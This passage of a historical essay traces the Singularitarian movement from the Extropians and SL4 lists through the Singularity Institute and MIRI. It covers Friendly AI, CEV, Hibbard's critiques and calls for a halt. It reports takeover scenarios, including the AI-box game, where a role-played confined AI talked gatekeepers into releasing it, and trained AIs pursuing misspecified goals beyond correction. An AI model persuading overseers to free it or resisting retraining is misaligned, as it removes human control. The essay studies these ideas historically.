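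Some people moved from the Extropians list to SL4 and then to LessWrong. According to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, the computer scientist Wei Dai posted to the first from 1997 to 2003, the second from 2002 to 2008, and the third from 2009.

### Three changes of view

The most important change was in members' views on the danger of AI. In December 1998 Bostrom told Yudkowsky on the Extropians list that he was not at all certain that a superintelligence would be moral. He thought a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad, but that whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on its motivations. He wanted people to build strong moral drives into it, including a high value on human survival, and to take as many precautions as they had time for.

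Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He feared that any mistake in a fixed set of values would grow as the AI became more intelligent. A badly worded rule about protecting humans, for instance, might keep people alive forever while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He wanted programmers to make the AI look for correct answers instead of giving it particular ones. He saw a 1% chance that such "coercions" could bring people to paradise when they would otherwise be exterminated. He even thought it would be immoral to ensure that superintelligences were kind to humans.

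Bostrom answered that safeguards could reduce the danger. For example, a clause could let humans or their descendants overrule the AI's other rules by a democratic decision. Yudkowsky had already said that if superintelligences were not bound by morality, he saw no way of finding that out "short of trying it".

Within about two years Yudkowsky was trying to work out how to put a morality into an AI. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, a much later essay, he recalled that in 2000 he believed building a superintelligence was right if anything was right, so nobody could have a fair reason to oppose it. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the new Singularity Institute, would presumably be one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a project that ignored that wish. He began to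 design a fallback morality in case life had no meaning, and the technical work slowly changed his mind about the rest of his position. He did not credit Bostrom or any list with his turn to AI morality.

This account is believable, since it makes Yudkowsky look worse than saying he followed the best argument would. But it does not rule out the list as a cause. The fallback was for a world in which superintelligences do not get their motives from pure logic, which is close to the possibility Bostrom had raised in 1998. Den Otter had pressed a similar worry in 1999. Yudkowsky had read and answered both, and people often remember accepting an idea better than they remember rejecting it earlier.

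Other members' views moved in the same direction. In October 2004, in the SL4 post *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, Michael Wilson called "let's just create a Singularity and see what happens" a deprecated sentiment, though it was nearly what Yudkowsky had proposed six years earlier. Worley's FAQ had offered a search by genetic algorithm as the movement's last resort, but Wilson warned against using genetic algorithms to build a general AI because they would wreck any system for keeping it friendly. He also saw faster hardware as a threat because it would let people with less and less understanding produce an AI that destroyed the world.

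Wilson also reported that several Singularitarians, himself included, had given up their libertarian ideals after thinking about what posthumans could do. One of his reasons appears in an exchange with another member, Sebastian Hagen, who was attracted to the idea of redesigning his own mind to work and never play. Wilson feared that minds stripped of everything but efficiency would outcompete the rest and fill the universe with selfish replicators. He thought nobody should be able to make such a change and claim resources afterwards unless everyone affected understood and approved, a condition that an Extropian who believed in Self-Direction would have had trouble accepting.

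The same thread shows that SL4 did not bring everyone to one view. Hagen said he wanted whatever had "objective moral relevance" but did not know what that was, so he aimed to get more intelligence applied to finding out. He added that if nothing had such relevance, his actions would not matter, so he could ignore that possibility. This is very close to the argument Yudkowsky had abandoned in 2000. Randall Randall still preferred nanotechnology to arrive before AI, and the discussion turned to whether people could escape a hostile AI by spaceship. Yudkowsky and Wilson thought an AI would hunt them down, but den Otter's old hope evidently still had supporters after five years of such replies.

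The lists changed people's arguments about takeoff and timing more than their conclusions. Yudkowsky conceded points to Hanson about the doubling argument and to den Otter about the date of uploading, but he still expected a hard takeoff and preferred AI. Keeping a conclusion after losing one argument for it is reasonable if other arguments remain, but neither exchange produced a shift like the one over the danger of AI.

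### Persuasion or selection?

Members of these lists agreed with one another far more than with the public. Discussion on the lists may have persuaded them, or they may already have thought that way when they joined.

There is good evidence that the lists drew people who were already inclined toward these ideas. Yudkowsky approved each member of the 1999 list individually, and he invited readers of "The Plan to Singularity" who already believed that the Singularity was a worthwhile goal and wanted to help make it happen. Wei Dai had founded a separate list in 1998 to discuss the theory that all possible worlds exist. Years later, in *everything-list and the Singularity*, he told its members that there seemed to be a very strong correlation between interest in their subject and interest in the Singularity, and that he had been interested in the Singularity before he started the list. The two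 subjects have little logical connection, so the correlation suggests that a certain kind of person sought out both.

Selection cannot easily explain the beliefs of Wilson and Worley, who both said they had changed their minds. In his memoir, Worley wrote that an important question on SL4 was whether artificial general intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky made many arguments that it would be dangerous, and Worley was "eventually convinced". He already belonged to the community by then, so this belief was not his reason for joining.

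Worley's memoir is weak evidence about dates, though. He wrote it more than twenty years after joining the Extropians list, and he says that parts of the story are hazy and that he has probably forgotten a lot. He remembers Yudkowsky working on Friendly AI from about the start of SL4, but Yudkowsky says he began to take the problem seriously only after Atkins was funding the institute, which opened five months after SL4 began. Worley also recalls the list dying down after a couple of years, but the arguments with Hagen and Randall took place in 2004. He also stayed in the community he describes, and someone who found the same arguments unconvincing and unsubscribed in 2001 would have been much less likely to write a memoir about it.

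Departures like that can make a group look persuaded when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose a list has 100 members, and half of them think AI is dangerous by default. If 40 of the doubters lose interest and leave, 50 of the remaining 60 members share the belief. Someone reading the archive would see growing agreement and could easily credit the arguments for it.

The lists may not have been very persuasive, since two long-standing critics did not change their minds. Hanson still disagreed with Yudkowsky after more than ten years of debate. In June 2006, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was still telling Yudkowsky on SL4 that he had not demonstrated a general problem with Hibbard's approach to AI (*Re: Two draft papers*). However, both men had public positions to defend, so they may have been harder to persuade than an ordinary reader.

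Members generally believed that greater-than-human intelligence was possible and worth working for before they joined the lists, so most of their agreement on this probably came from selection. Persuasion mattered more for questions they had not yet thought through, such as whether an AI would be moral without help. Several members ended up near Yudkowsky's new position on that question, and selection for their earlier enthusiasm would not explain the change. Private email, his web essays and the institute's publications could all have contributed as much as the lists did, and most of the same people were reading all of them.

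The archives don't show how large each effect was, because they include only people who posted. The Extropians list had 2,000 authors and must also have had many readers who never wrote anything. If Bostrom convinced one of those readers in 1998, the archives wouldn't show it. Measuring persuasion would require a record of what people believed when they joined and again some years later. Yudkowsky collected something like the first half of that record in 1999, when he asked applicants how long they had known about the Singularity and what they wanted to work on, but they answered by private email.

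## How did the movement change after the Singularity Institute was founded?

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the morals of AI while the Singularity Institute was paying him to build an AI. He had founded the institute with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins), and the Atkinses funded it. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000 and quotes the purpose that the institute stated on its tax forms until 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

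### A small private team

In September 2000, Natasha Vita-More, a leading Extropian, asked whether the institute would do research on the coming Singularity or "exercise a belief system". Atkins quoted Yudkowsky's answer in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...*: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence."

By then Yudkowsky had given up much of "The Plan to Singularity". In May 2000 he had published a new design for a seed AI, "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a", and told the Extropians list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". On 1 September he marked large parts of the Plan obsolete. He explained in a note at the top that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not intend to use open-source development. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than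 he now expected.

Yudkowsky had written in "The Plan to Singularity" that a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget to build. Eight months later, he thought a few people might manage it. Only his theory had changed, and nobody had tested it by building anything. Dropping open source also removed the problem of giving everyone a dangerous technology, but he didn't cite that as his reason.

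Flare, the programming language that had inspired the Plan, lasted a little longer than the rest of it. The institute began developing Flare in July 2001 under a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin and cancelled the project in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", so it had not yet built much of its private team. The institute's aims were still as ambitious as before. When it became a tax-exempt charity in April 2001, it announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity". It was also starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects.

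### Benevolence as a design problem

In a series of autobiographical posts in September 2008, Yudkowsky called his early trust in the ethics of a superintelligence a mistake. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he wrote that he had taken "a mysterious view of morality", and he called his younger self "Eliezer1997", as if writing about someone else. The word "mysterious" seems right, because he had expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what was good and then do it, but had never described what in the machine would make it act on what it discovered.

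Timelines dates Yudkowsky's "naturalistic awakening", when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, to between 2000 and 2003. His first long work on the problem, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), therefore comes from the middle of this change. It defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans. Because this definition also covers far more advanced AIs, he ruled out any method that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. Such methods might work well for a while, but would fail once the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that people could not forcibly constrain an AI.

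In 2002, Yudkowsky turned the last assumption into a game. He played an AI confined to a computer, and another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. Both gatekeepers that year let him out, as did a third in 2005. He did not publish the conversations, so nobody can check what persuaded them, and three volunteers from his own circle are a small sample. Still, he got out without the advantage of Vinge's imagined prisoner, which thought far faster than its guards.

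Instead of confining the AI, Yudkowsky wanted to build one that would correct its makers' mistakes. In outline, the design works like this:

1. The programmers give the AI a first description of Friendly behaviour, which it treats as an imperfect attempt to express something and not as the last word.
2. The AI models the causes that produced the description, including the programmers' intentions and errors. If someone mistyped a goal, for example, it could recognise that the typing error was no part of what they meant.
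3. As it learns more about people, it separates what all humans share, and the traits that everyone has to a greater or lesser degree, from what is peculiar to one personality. It bases its morality on the shared material, so that its programmers' quirks drop out.

To show how such an AI could settle some disputes, he imagined a planet where Dexters and Sinisters fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out and send the cars to that side. Most moral disputes cannot be reduced so neatly to a question of fact, as he admitted when he said he could find no real example.

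The design reflects Yudkowsky's old fear of giving an AI a fixed list of values, but he no longer relied on intelligence alone to find the right ones. The programmers now had to build in the wish to look for them.

### The Sysop

"Creating Friendly AI" discusses the possibility that a powerful Friendly AI would become a "Sysop", a name borrowed from the system operators who ran computer bulletin boards. Yudkowsky imagined this superintelligence acting as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. An ordinary operating system lets each program use its own memory as it likes but stops it from overwriting another program's. Similarly, the Sysop would let people reshape their own bodies, minds or shares of matter, but it would not carry out an action that harmed someone against their will. Yudkowsky summarized what a Friendly AI should achieve as an end to "involuntary pain,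 death, coercion, and stupidity". The word "involuntary" is important because a person who wanted to suffer or die could do so.

The Sysop would have solved the problem that first led Yudkowsky to want AI, because nobody could fight a nanotechnological war if the Sysop controlled how matter could be used. But it fit oddly with the movement's politics. Its rule was the libertarian one against starting the use of force, yet the Sysop would enforce it as a single authority with more power than any state has ever had, and nobody could leave its territory. An Extropian could accept this only by trusting the Sysop completely, so the plan again depended on getting its goals right.

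### Whose wishes should count?

By 2004 Yudkowsky no longer wanted programmers to choose an arrangement like the Sysop for everyone. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what people would want if they were wiser, and act on the parts they would agree on. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

"Volition" here means something other than a decision. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A does what he asked without helping him, since he chose it only because he guessed wrong. In Yudkowsky's sense Fred's volition is for box B. The AI would extrapolate each person's volition by asking what they would want under several changes:

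- If they knew more. Fred would ask for box B.
- If they thought faster. With another week to think, a person who planned to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would prefer a simpler method.
- If they were more the people they wished they were. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so the AI leaves it out.
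- If they had grown up farther together. The AI models people influencing one another, because nobody develops alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky used three terms to describe how far the AI could trust such a prediction. "Spread" is unpredictability in what someone would want, and "muddle" is self-contradiction, as when a person would complain whether or not they got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Coherence is strong agreement between many people's volitions, with little spread or muddle. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled wish of 60%.

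The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. That would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but a decent reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

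CEV still requires someone to make moral choices about how to extrapolate people's wishes, such as how much weight to give a minority's strong preferences against a majority's weak ones, and whether to extrapolate people before or after taking away their hatred. Yudkowsky hoped that the process could revise these choices itself by working out how people would want the AI to extrapolate them, but it needs an initial method for doing so.

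Yudkowsky was dissatisfied with his Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) proposal almost at once. He had joked in the introduction that it should not become badly out of date until late June, then added an update that read, "Actually, it took two days." According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he thought he had confused CEV as a starting procedure with CEV as a nice place to live.

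In the same essay, he argued that faster computers shortened the time available to solve the problem of Friendly AI. In 1996 he had welcomed them as the engine of the Singularity. He listed ways to wipe out the human species and thought all of them easier than Friendly AI. Moore's law made wiping out humanity easier every year, because with enough computing power people could stumble on a self-improving program without understanding it. More computing power, he wrote, "helps not at all" with Friendly AI. He gave two examples of careless design. An AI rewarded through a button might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its reward, and one trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

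### Hibbard's objections

The smiley-face example was a criticism of a proposal Bill Hibbard made in 2001. He had suggested that designers train machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then make that happiness the innate goal of more intelligent machines. Hibbard was also the most persistent critic of the institute's plans.

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, made four objections. The most important was that the institute ignored politics. He argued that corporations and governments would own the largest AIs and give them their own values, which meant profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. He thought only a public movement and a regulator could make the AIs serve everyone. He also objected that the institute's guidelines did not rigorously define words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken",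 so a powerful organisation could define them to suit itself. His third objection was that the AI could work out what friendliness was only after becoming superintelligent, so the programmers would choose the values that guided it until then. Finally, he thought Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities on evidence, was too narrow a model of intelligence without learning from experience and reward.

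Yudkowsky replied within a day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He agreed that "Creating Friendly AI" was "confessedly incomplete" and that the missing definitions were alarming, but he conceded nothing on politics. "There is nothing to fight over," he wrote. He believed that anyone who knew how to give an AI any chosen values would also know how to give it values that fairly represented humanity. People who only wanted power, he thought, would never understand the problem well enough to succeed and would destroy the world by accident. He therefore described fighting over an AI's values as fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

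Yudkowsky then listed assumptions that he rejected but thought Hibbard's politics required, including that AIs would improve gradually and at about the same rate everywhere, and that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe. Later that month, as quoted in Hibbard's reply of 29 May, Yudkowsky said that no supporter of AI regulation he had met could, when challenged, name one specific rule, in enforceable detail, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. Hibbard answered that his case for regulation rested on how likely unsafe AI was without it.

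Yudkowsky's reply on politics has a gap, because a person can be brilliant enough to solve the technical problem of AI and still be unkind or want to rule. He found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered the subject would use it for something "so small and mean". This sounds much like his old belief that intelligence brings ethics with it, now applied to programmers.

Yudkowsky was stronger on the technical question. Hibbard had proposed human happiness, as judged by experts in human behaviour, as the AI's goal. In a passage quoted in Hibbard's message of 30 May, Yudkowsky answered that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy it. The system would appear to work until the AI had the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard later protested that a superintelligence would hardly mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy human. In June 2006, in *Re: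 Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky said this assumed that the AI would care what its designers had meant. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. It would know the difference between a person and a picture, but it would have learned a goal that both satisfied, and by the time it could act on the difference, nobody would be able to retrain it.

Yudkowsky did not show that every trained system must learn such a goal, and Hibbard had already proposed that the machine keep learning from people what happiness is. But anyone who relies on the machine's intelligence to prevent the error has to explain why the machine would consider it an error. Yudkowsky had not asked himself that question before 2000, and he told Hibbard that he had made a version of the same mistake for years. In the same message he said that he no longer held the ideas in "Creating Friendly AI", though he accepted that people could fairly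 quote it as an example of what not to do.

Hibbard thought CEV an improvement, but his *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) argued that humanity's extrapolated wishes might never converge. He pointed out that if the AI then shut itself down, as Yudkowsky wanted, nothing would stop someone else from building a less scrupulous one. He also doubted that the institute could finish its AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he expected the US government to take over the project, much as it had tried to suppress an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, invented in 1977. Yudkowsky's plan did not adequately address these risks, because it depended on his small team finishing first and included no way to hold back competitors.

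The quarrel ended amicably. According to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's list of his writings, in 2012 he wrote an article on the error in his 2001 proposal, won the institute's prize for the best AI safety paper at a conference, and became a research associate of the institute. He continued to argue for transparency and public control of AI.

### Goertzel and Karnofsky

Ben Goertzel had praised "Creating Friendly AI" as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years. During the 2003 argument he traced the dispute to takeoff speed, in a passage quoted in Hibbard's message of 26 May. People who expected one radical insight to make a single system advance rapidly worried about that system's design. People who expected AI to arrive gradually thought there would be time to watch it and respond. This difference explains a lot of the disagreement, because regulation is of little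 use against a machine that goes from harmless to unstoppable in a week, and a perfect initial design matters less if engineers have twenty years to fix mistakes.

Goertzel became the institute's director of research in 2007 and led its work on OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI. The institute had briefly returned to the method it abandoned in 2000. It then lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. That October he attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI without a proof of its friendliness would almost certainly end the human race. He said nobody had made a convincing argument for this idea, and he doubted that anyone could prove an AI friendly. He wanted researchers to build early, limited systems and learn from how they behaved. Yudkowsky's argument about the mannequins is the obvious reply to this proposal, since a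 weak system may behave well only because it is weak, but it doesn't address Goertzel's complaint about proof.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the same worry to the institute's own work in May 2012. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* quotes his view that an AI set to maximise even a "Friendly" goal would be "extraordinarily dangerous". If he was right, an AI that the institute sincerely believed had the right goal could be as deadly as one built carelessly by someone else, because a machine that powerful would act on any mistake in the theory before anyone could learn from it.

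### Kurzweil, the Summits and the lost name

As the institute grew more worried, "Singularitarian" took on a milder meaning. Around 2001, Ray Kurzweil had described the Singularity as technological change so fast and deep that it would be "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined a Singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

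Kurzweil's definition dropped both of Yudkowsky's requirements, so a Singularitarian no longer had to think the Singularity desirable or do anything about it. Even Bill Joy, who wanted to prevent it, would arguably qualify. Kurzweil also expected the Singularity to arrive on schedule whatever any small group did, which left activists little to do. His book reached far more readers than the Principles had, so most people encountered the term in his sense.

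The institute helped spread the movement's ideas. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and a year later the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 in donations and joined its board of advisors. On 13 May 2006 it held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University, which the *San Francisco Chronicle* called a "coming-out party" for transhumanism. The speakers included Kurzweil, Thiel, Bostrom, Drexler and More, as well as the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had argued against transhumanist technologies. Hibbard complained that nobody represented those who wanted to regulate AI without banning it.

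The Summits ran every year until October 2012, and their audience and subject grew steadily wider. The magician James Randi spoke in 2010, as did Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind that year. Ken Jennings, the quiz champion beaten by IBM's Watson, appeared in 2011, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker in 2012. This contrasted with the Plan, in which Yudkowsky had hoped there would be no fashionable television programmes about the Singularity.

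Meanwhile nobody at the institute was building a superintelligence. In a February 2011 conversation recorded by GiveWell (2011), its staff described their outreach as groundwork for a Friendly AI team "in the future". The Summit made a small profit, and Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year. The purposes that the institute stated on its tax forms show the same retreat from building, as Timelines records them:

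| Years | Stated purpose, in brief |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | develop safe, self-modifying general AI and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology |
| 2013–2015 | ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build one "as necessary" |

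In December 2012 the institute sold its name, its web domain and the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had helped to found. On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It cut back its public outreach and concentrated on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

People gradually stopped calling themselves "Singularitarians." There was no longer an institute associated with the word, and newcomers from LessWrong learned to talk about rationality and AI risk instead. The word also implied an eagerness that fewer and fewer of the people who had once used it felt.

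### The call for a halt

MIRI later received large donations, including a $7.7 million grant in 2020, but its researchers did not solve the problem. By 2023 its leaders had concluded that continued AI development would by default lead to human extinction. In January 2024 they announced that they would now prioritize policy and public communication, and that they wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better.

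Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Its main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals. They train it, adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well.
2. Many different drives could produce the same good behaviour during training, so the AI will probably end up wanting something its makers did not intend.
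3. A superintelligence with such aims would have other uses for the matter and energy that people need, and no reason to spare them.
4. People would not be able to stop it.
5. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

Readers of the old lists would recognise most of this. Step 2 is the argument about mannequins that Yudkowsky used against Hibbard, and step 3 answers two questions he had left open in 1998: whether superintelligences would need more matter and whether they would value humans. Step 2 is also the easiest to doubt, because showing that training need not produce the intended goals does not show that it will miss them by enough to kill everyone. People who expect AI to improve gradually can also hope to notice the error and correct it, as Goertzel had argued earlier.

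*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for governments to ban the development of superintelligence everywhere and to monitor the specialised chips it depends on. The book suggests that nobody should have more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international supervision. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* in March 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

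### What happened to Nonsuppression?

Yudkowsky now wants a ban on building superintelligence, backed by force, which clearly breaches the principle of Nonsuppression. In 1999 he was willing to suppress the spread of a dangerous technology but never its creation. In its list of policies, "Creating Friendly AI" puts a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign only beside selective support for good projects.

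The first premise to change was that a superintelligence would probably have a conscience. Without that premise, AI is no longer the cure for nanotechnological war and becomes another way for everyone to die. Yudkowsky's view on this question is now close to that of den Otter, his old opponent on the Extropians list. The case for a truce between rival technologies also fails, since Yudkowsky no longer thinks anyone could survive the success of AI.

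He also no longer believes that the best researchers can be trusted to get it right. Hibbard quoted the institute in 2003 as saying that the most advanced projects would have the brightest people, who were the most likely to handle Friendly AI. In the 2025 book, the most advanced projects are the danger. That undoes the old argument that a ban leaves the work to worse people, because it hardly matters which developer is left if every one would fail.

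Two other changes came from outside Yudkowsky's philosophy. Nanotechnological weapons never arrived, so waiting no longer means losing a race with them. Building advanced AI also turned out to take enormous data centres full of chips that very few companies can make. No inspector could have policed the secret network of home computers that he imagined in 2000. A government may still be unable to tell whether a design is safe, as he told Hibbard, but it can count chips. His own side has now met the challenge he set in 2003 by naming a specific rule that someone could try to enforce. Rival governments might not all enforce it, however, because Vinge's argument about competition applies to them as much as ever. Cheaper training methods could also weaken the rule.

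Much of the old outlook survives. Yudkowsky still thinks that superintelligence is possible, that it could arrive suddenly, and that the first one would determine everyone's future. He still denies that there can be a private victory. His claim that no country can win a race to superintelligence repeats the principle of Globalism, which compared the Singularity to a tidal wave, though he now says the result would be everyone's death. He was also willing to see force used in 1999, when he was content to let one company stop the spread of nanotechnology, but he now asks governments to act together under a treaty.

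He hasn't renounced the hope either. He has spoken in favour of making human beings more intelligent first, so that better minds than his can attempt the problem, roughly as some members of the Extropians list urged in 1999. It is hard to say whether he is still a Singularitarian by his own definition. The Principles allow a person to work for just one kind of Singularity, but they also require that person to be making a Singularity more likely, and for now he is trying to prevent every kind that anyone knows how to build.

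## Was Singularitarianism a religion, a political ideology or a technical programme?

Singularitarians generally saw their work as an engineering project, but many outsiders disagreed. Scholars of religion recognised an old hope of salvation in their plans, and political critics saw beliefs that suited the rich and powerful. More than one of these descriptions could be right, since a group can hope for salvation, serve someone's interests and write software at the same time.

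### Salvation by machine

The best-developed case for the religious reading comes from a professor of religious studies. Robert Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, considered the belief that computers will soon become "transcendently intelligent" and that people will upload their minds into them. He attributed it to the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. His 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* compares popular books by roboticists and futurists, above all Moravec and Kurzweil, with apocalypses that Jews and Christians wrote about two thousand years ago. He found the same pattern in both:

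1. The world is divided between good and bad, and people feel out of place in it because the bad side is winning. For the ancient writers the bad side was evil powers, and for the modern ones it is the slow, forgetful, mortal body.
2. A new world will soon replace this one.
3. People will receive better bodies so that they can live in it.

Evolution and exponential curves guarantee this outcome in the modern texts, as God does in the ancient ones. Geraci also argued that such promises help roboticists win prestige and research money.

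Other scholars agree about the ancestry. DeLashmutt, in *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, found a "techno-theological eschatology", or doctrine of the last things, in Kurzweil, Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler. Sherbert (2024), in *Transhumanism*, a doctoral dissertation, called transhumanism a survival of Christian ideology in secular form. But Kurzweil and Moravec were not members of the small group that formed around 2000, so the comparison needs checking against that group's own texts:

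| Feature of apocalyptic religion | Parallel | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Salvation | Worley expected "an end to pain and suffering" | Yudkowsky wrote that it "can never be a promise" |
| Immortality | people could live forever, or die when they felt like it | technology would provide it, to unbelievers as well |
| An imminent turning point | most members expected it by about 2030 | people had to bring it about and might fail |
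| A higher being | a superintelligence | people would build it, and it might not care about them |
| A final catastrophe | Worley's worst case was the end of all computation in the universe | bad engineering would cause it, not a judgement on sinners |
| A creed | the Principles | members could renounce most of it and remain Singularitarians |

The group had no worship or holy days, and nobody in it held an office like a priest's.

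Yudkowsky's ban on mystical language answers only part of Geraci's case. It rules out prayer as a way of building an AI, but Geraci was comparing people's hopes rather than their methods. The uncertainty in the right-hand column is a better answer, because readers of an apocalyptic text know that good will win, and Yudkowsky did not know whether it would.

Even a perfect match with religion would not show that Singularitarian predictions are false. A commenter known as "Utilitarian" made this point under *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a blog post by Dale Carrico, a teacher of rhetoric and one of the movement's harshest critics. People take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics from similar motives, the commenter wrote, so someone still has to examine whether the treatment works. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan replied to a later version of the religion charge that atheists have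 looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If working together for a better world makes a religion, Brennan wrote, "I'm all for religion." This reply is too quick, because Singularitarians hoped that one event would permanently end every kind of suffering, and few humanists have expected that.

The religious reading is most useful for explaining why people found the idea so moving. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not show an abused child any evidence of powerful forces for good in the world. But he wrote that he and others were working to create such a power, "and while that's true, there's hope." Religions have often offered this sort of comfort. Yudkowsky's message of hope is hard to reconcile with Worley's claim that most Singularitarians attached little or no emotional value to their beliefs and had even stopped using the word "belief".

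Some critics go further and call the movement a cult. John Horgan, a science journalist who debated Kurzweil as the "token skeptic" at the 2008 Singularity Summit, still used the word in *The Singularity Cult* (2025). A commenter on Carrico's blog who signed as jimf took a definition from a book on gurus, in which a cult is a group whose leader can't be challenged and is considered infallible. Utilitarian answered that no single guru led a movement containing Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Moravec, who criticised one another's ideas. Some of these people never joined the Singularitarian lists, but the smaller group that did doesn't fit the definition either. Hanson, den Otter, Hibbard and Goertzel all challenged Yudkowsky in public for years, and Yudkowsky himself announced his largest errors.

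### Cybernetic totalism and "superlative" technology

In his 2000 essay "One Half a Manifesto", Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had helped to create virtual reality, attacked "cybernetic totalism", his name for a set of beliefs he thought many of his colleagues shared. Its followers, he wrote, think that people are nothing but patterns of information, that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity, and that Moore's law will make computers better as well as faster, until they overwhelm everything else, perhaps around 2020. Lanier replied that software had hardly improved as hardware sped up. He also feared that people who treat computers as minds would lower their standards for what a mind is.

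His point about software was a good objection to Yudkowsky's 1996 doubling argument, but some of the people he might have had in mind already accepted it. Vinge thought that if the Singularity never happened, bad software would be the most likely reason, and Worley considered software more important than hardware.

Carrico disagreed more deeply with the idea that people are information. Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist whom Carrico quoted at length on the IEET website, assumed that nothing is supernatural. He concluded that bodies and minds are machines, that "I am the information encoded in my brain", and that engineers will one day copy this information into longer-lasting hardware. Carrico answered that a machine is something that somebody devised. A body can be open to scientific study without being a machine, he argued, and calling it one assumes that someone could devise a better one.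 Carrico was right about the logic, but Prisco could drop the word "machine" and still argue that a brain works by physical processes that engineers might reproduce. Rejecting the supernatural does not settle whether the copy would be Prisco.

Carrico criticised what he called superlativity, the pursuit of superintelligence, "superlongevity" and "superabundance". He thought these were secular versions of God's attributes. His main objections were political. He thought talk of these goals distracts the public from urgent decisions about technology and encourages elitist attitudes that help those already in power, whatever politics its speakers profess. He also saw superlativity as an extreme form of ideas about progress that governments and corporations already held.

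Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, gladly accepted the description and called the three goals "a perfect summary of what we want and need". In *Achievement of Superlative Futurology* (2009), Carrico replied that these goals were not the sort of thing anyone could achieve. This objection is fair if "superlongevity" means literal immortality, which Utilitarian also considered radically unlikely. It is less convincing if the term means living for three hundred years, because people would know when they had succeeded. In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009), Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, agreed with Carrico that superlativity was nonsensical and harmful, but denied that transhumanism depended on it.

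The movement's documents give the charge of elitism some support. Yudkowsky had wanted to keep politicians and most of the public out of the matter. Worley wrote that Singularitarians were interested only in finding people who could help, not in spreading their ideas to everyone. He advised readers who feared the Singularity to "refrain from trying to block our efforts" and to work on making the technology safe instead. This let people choose how to help but gave them no say in whether the project should go ahead. However, hardly anyone powerful had heard of Singularitarians in 2000, and they did not serve the powerful in any obvious way.

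### The TESCREAL argument

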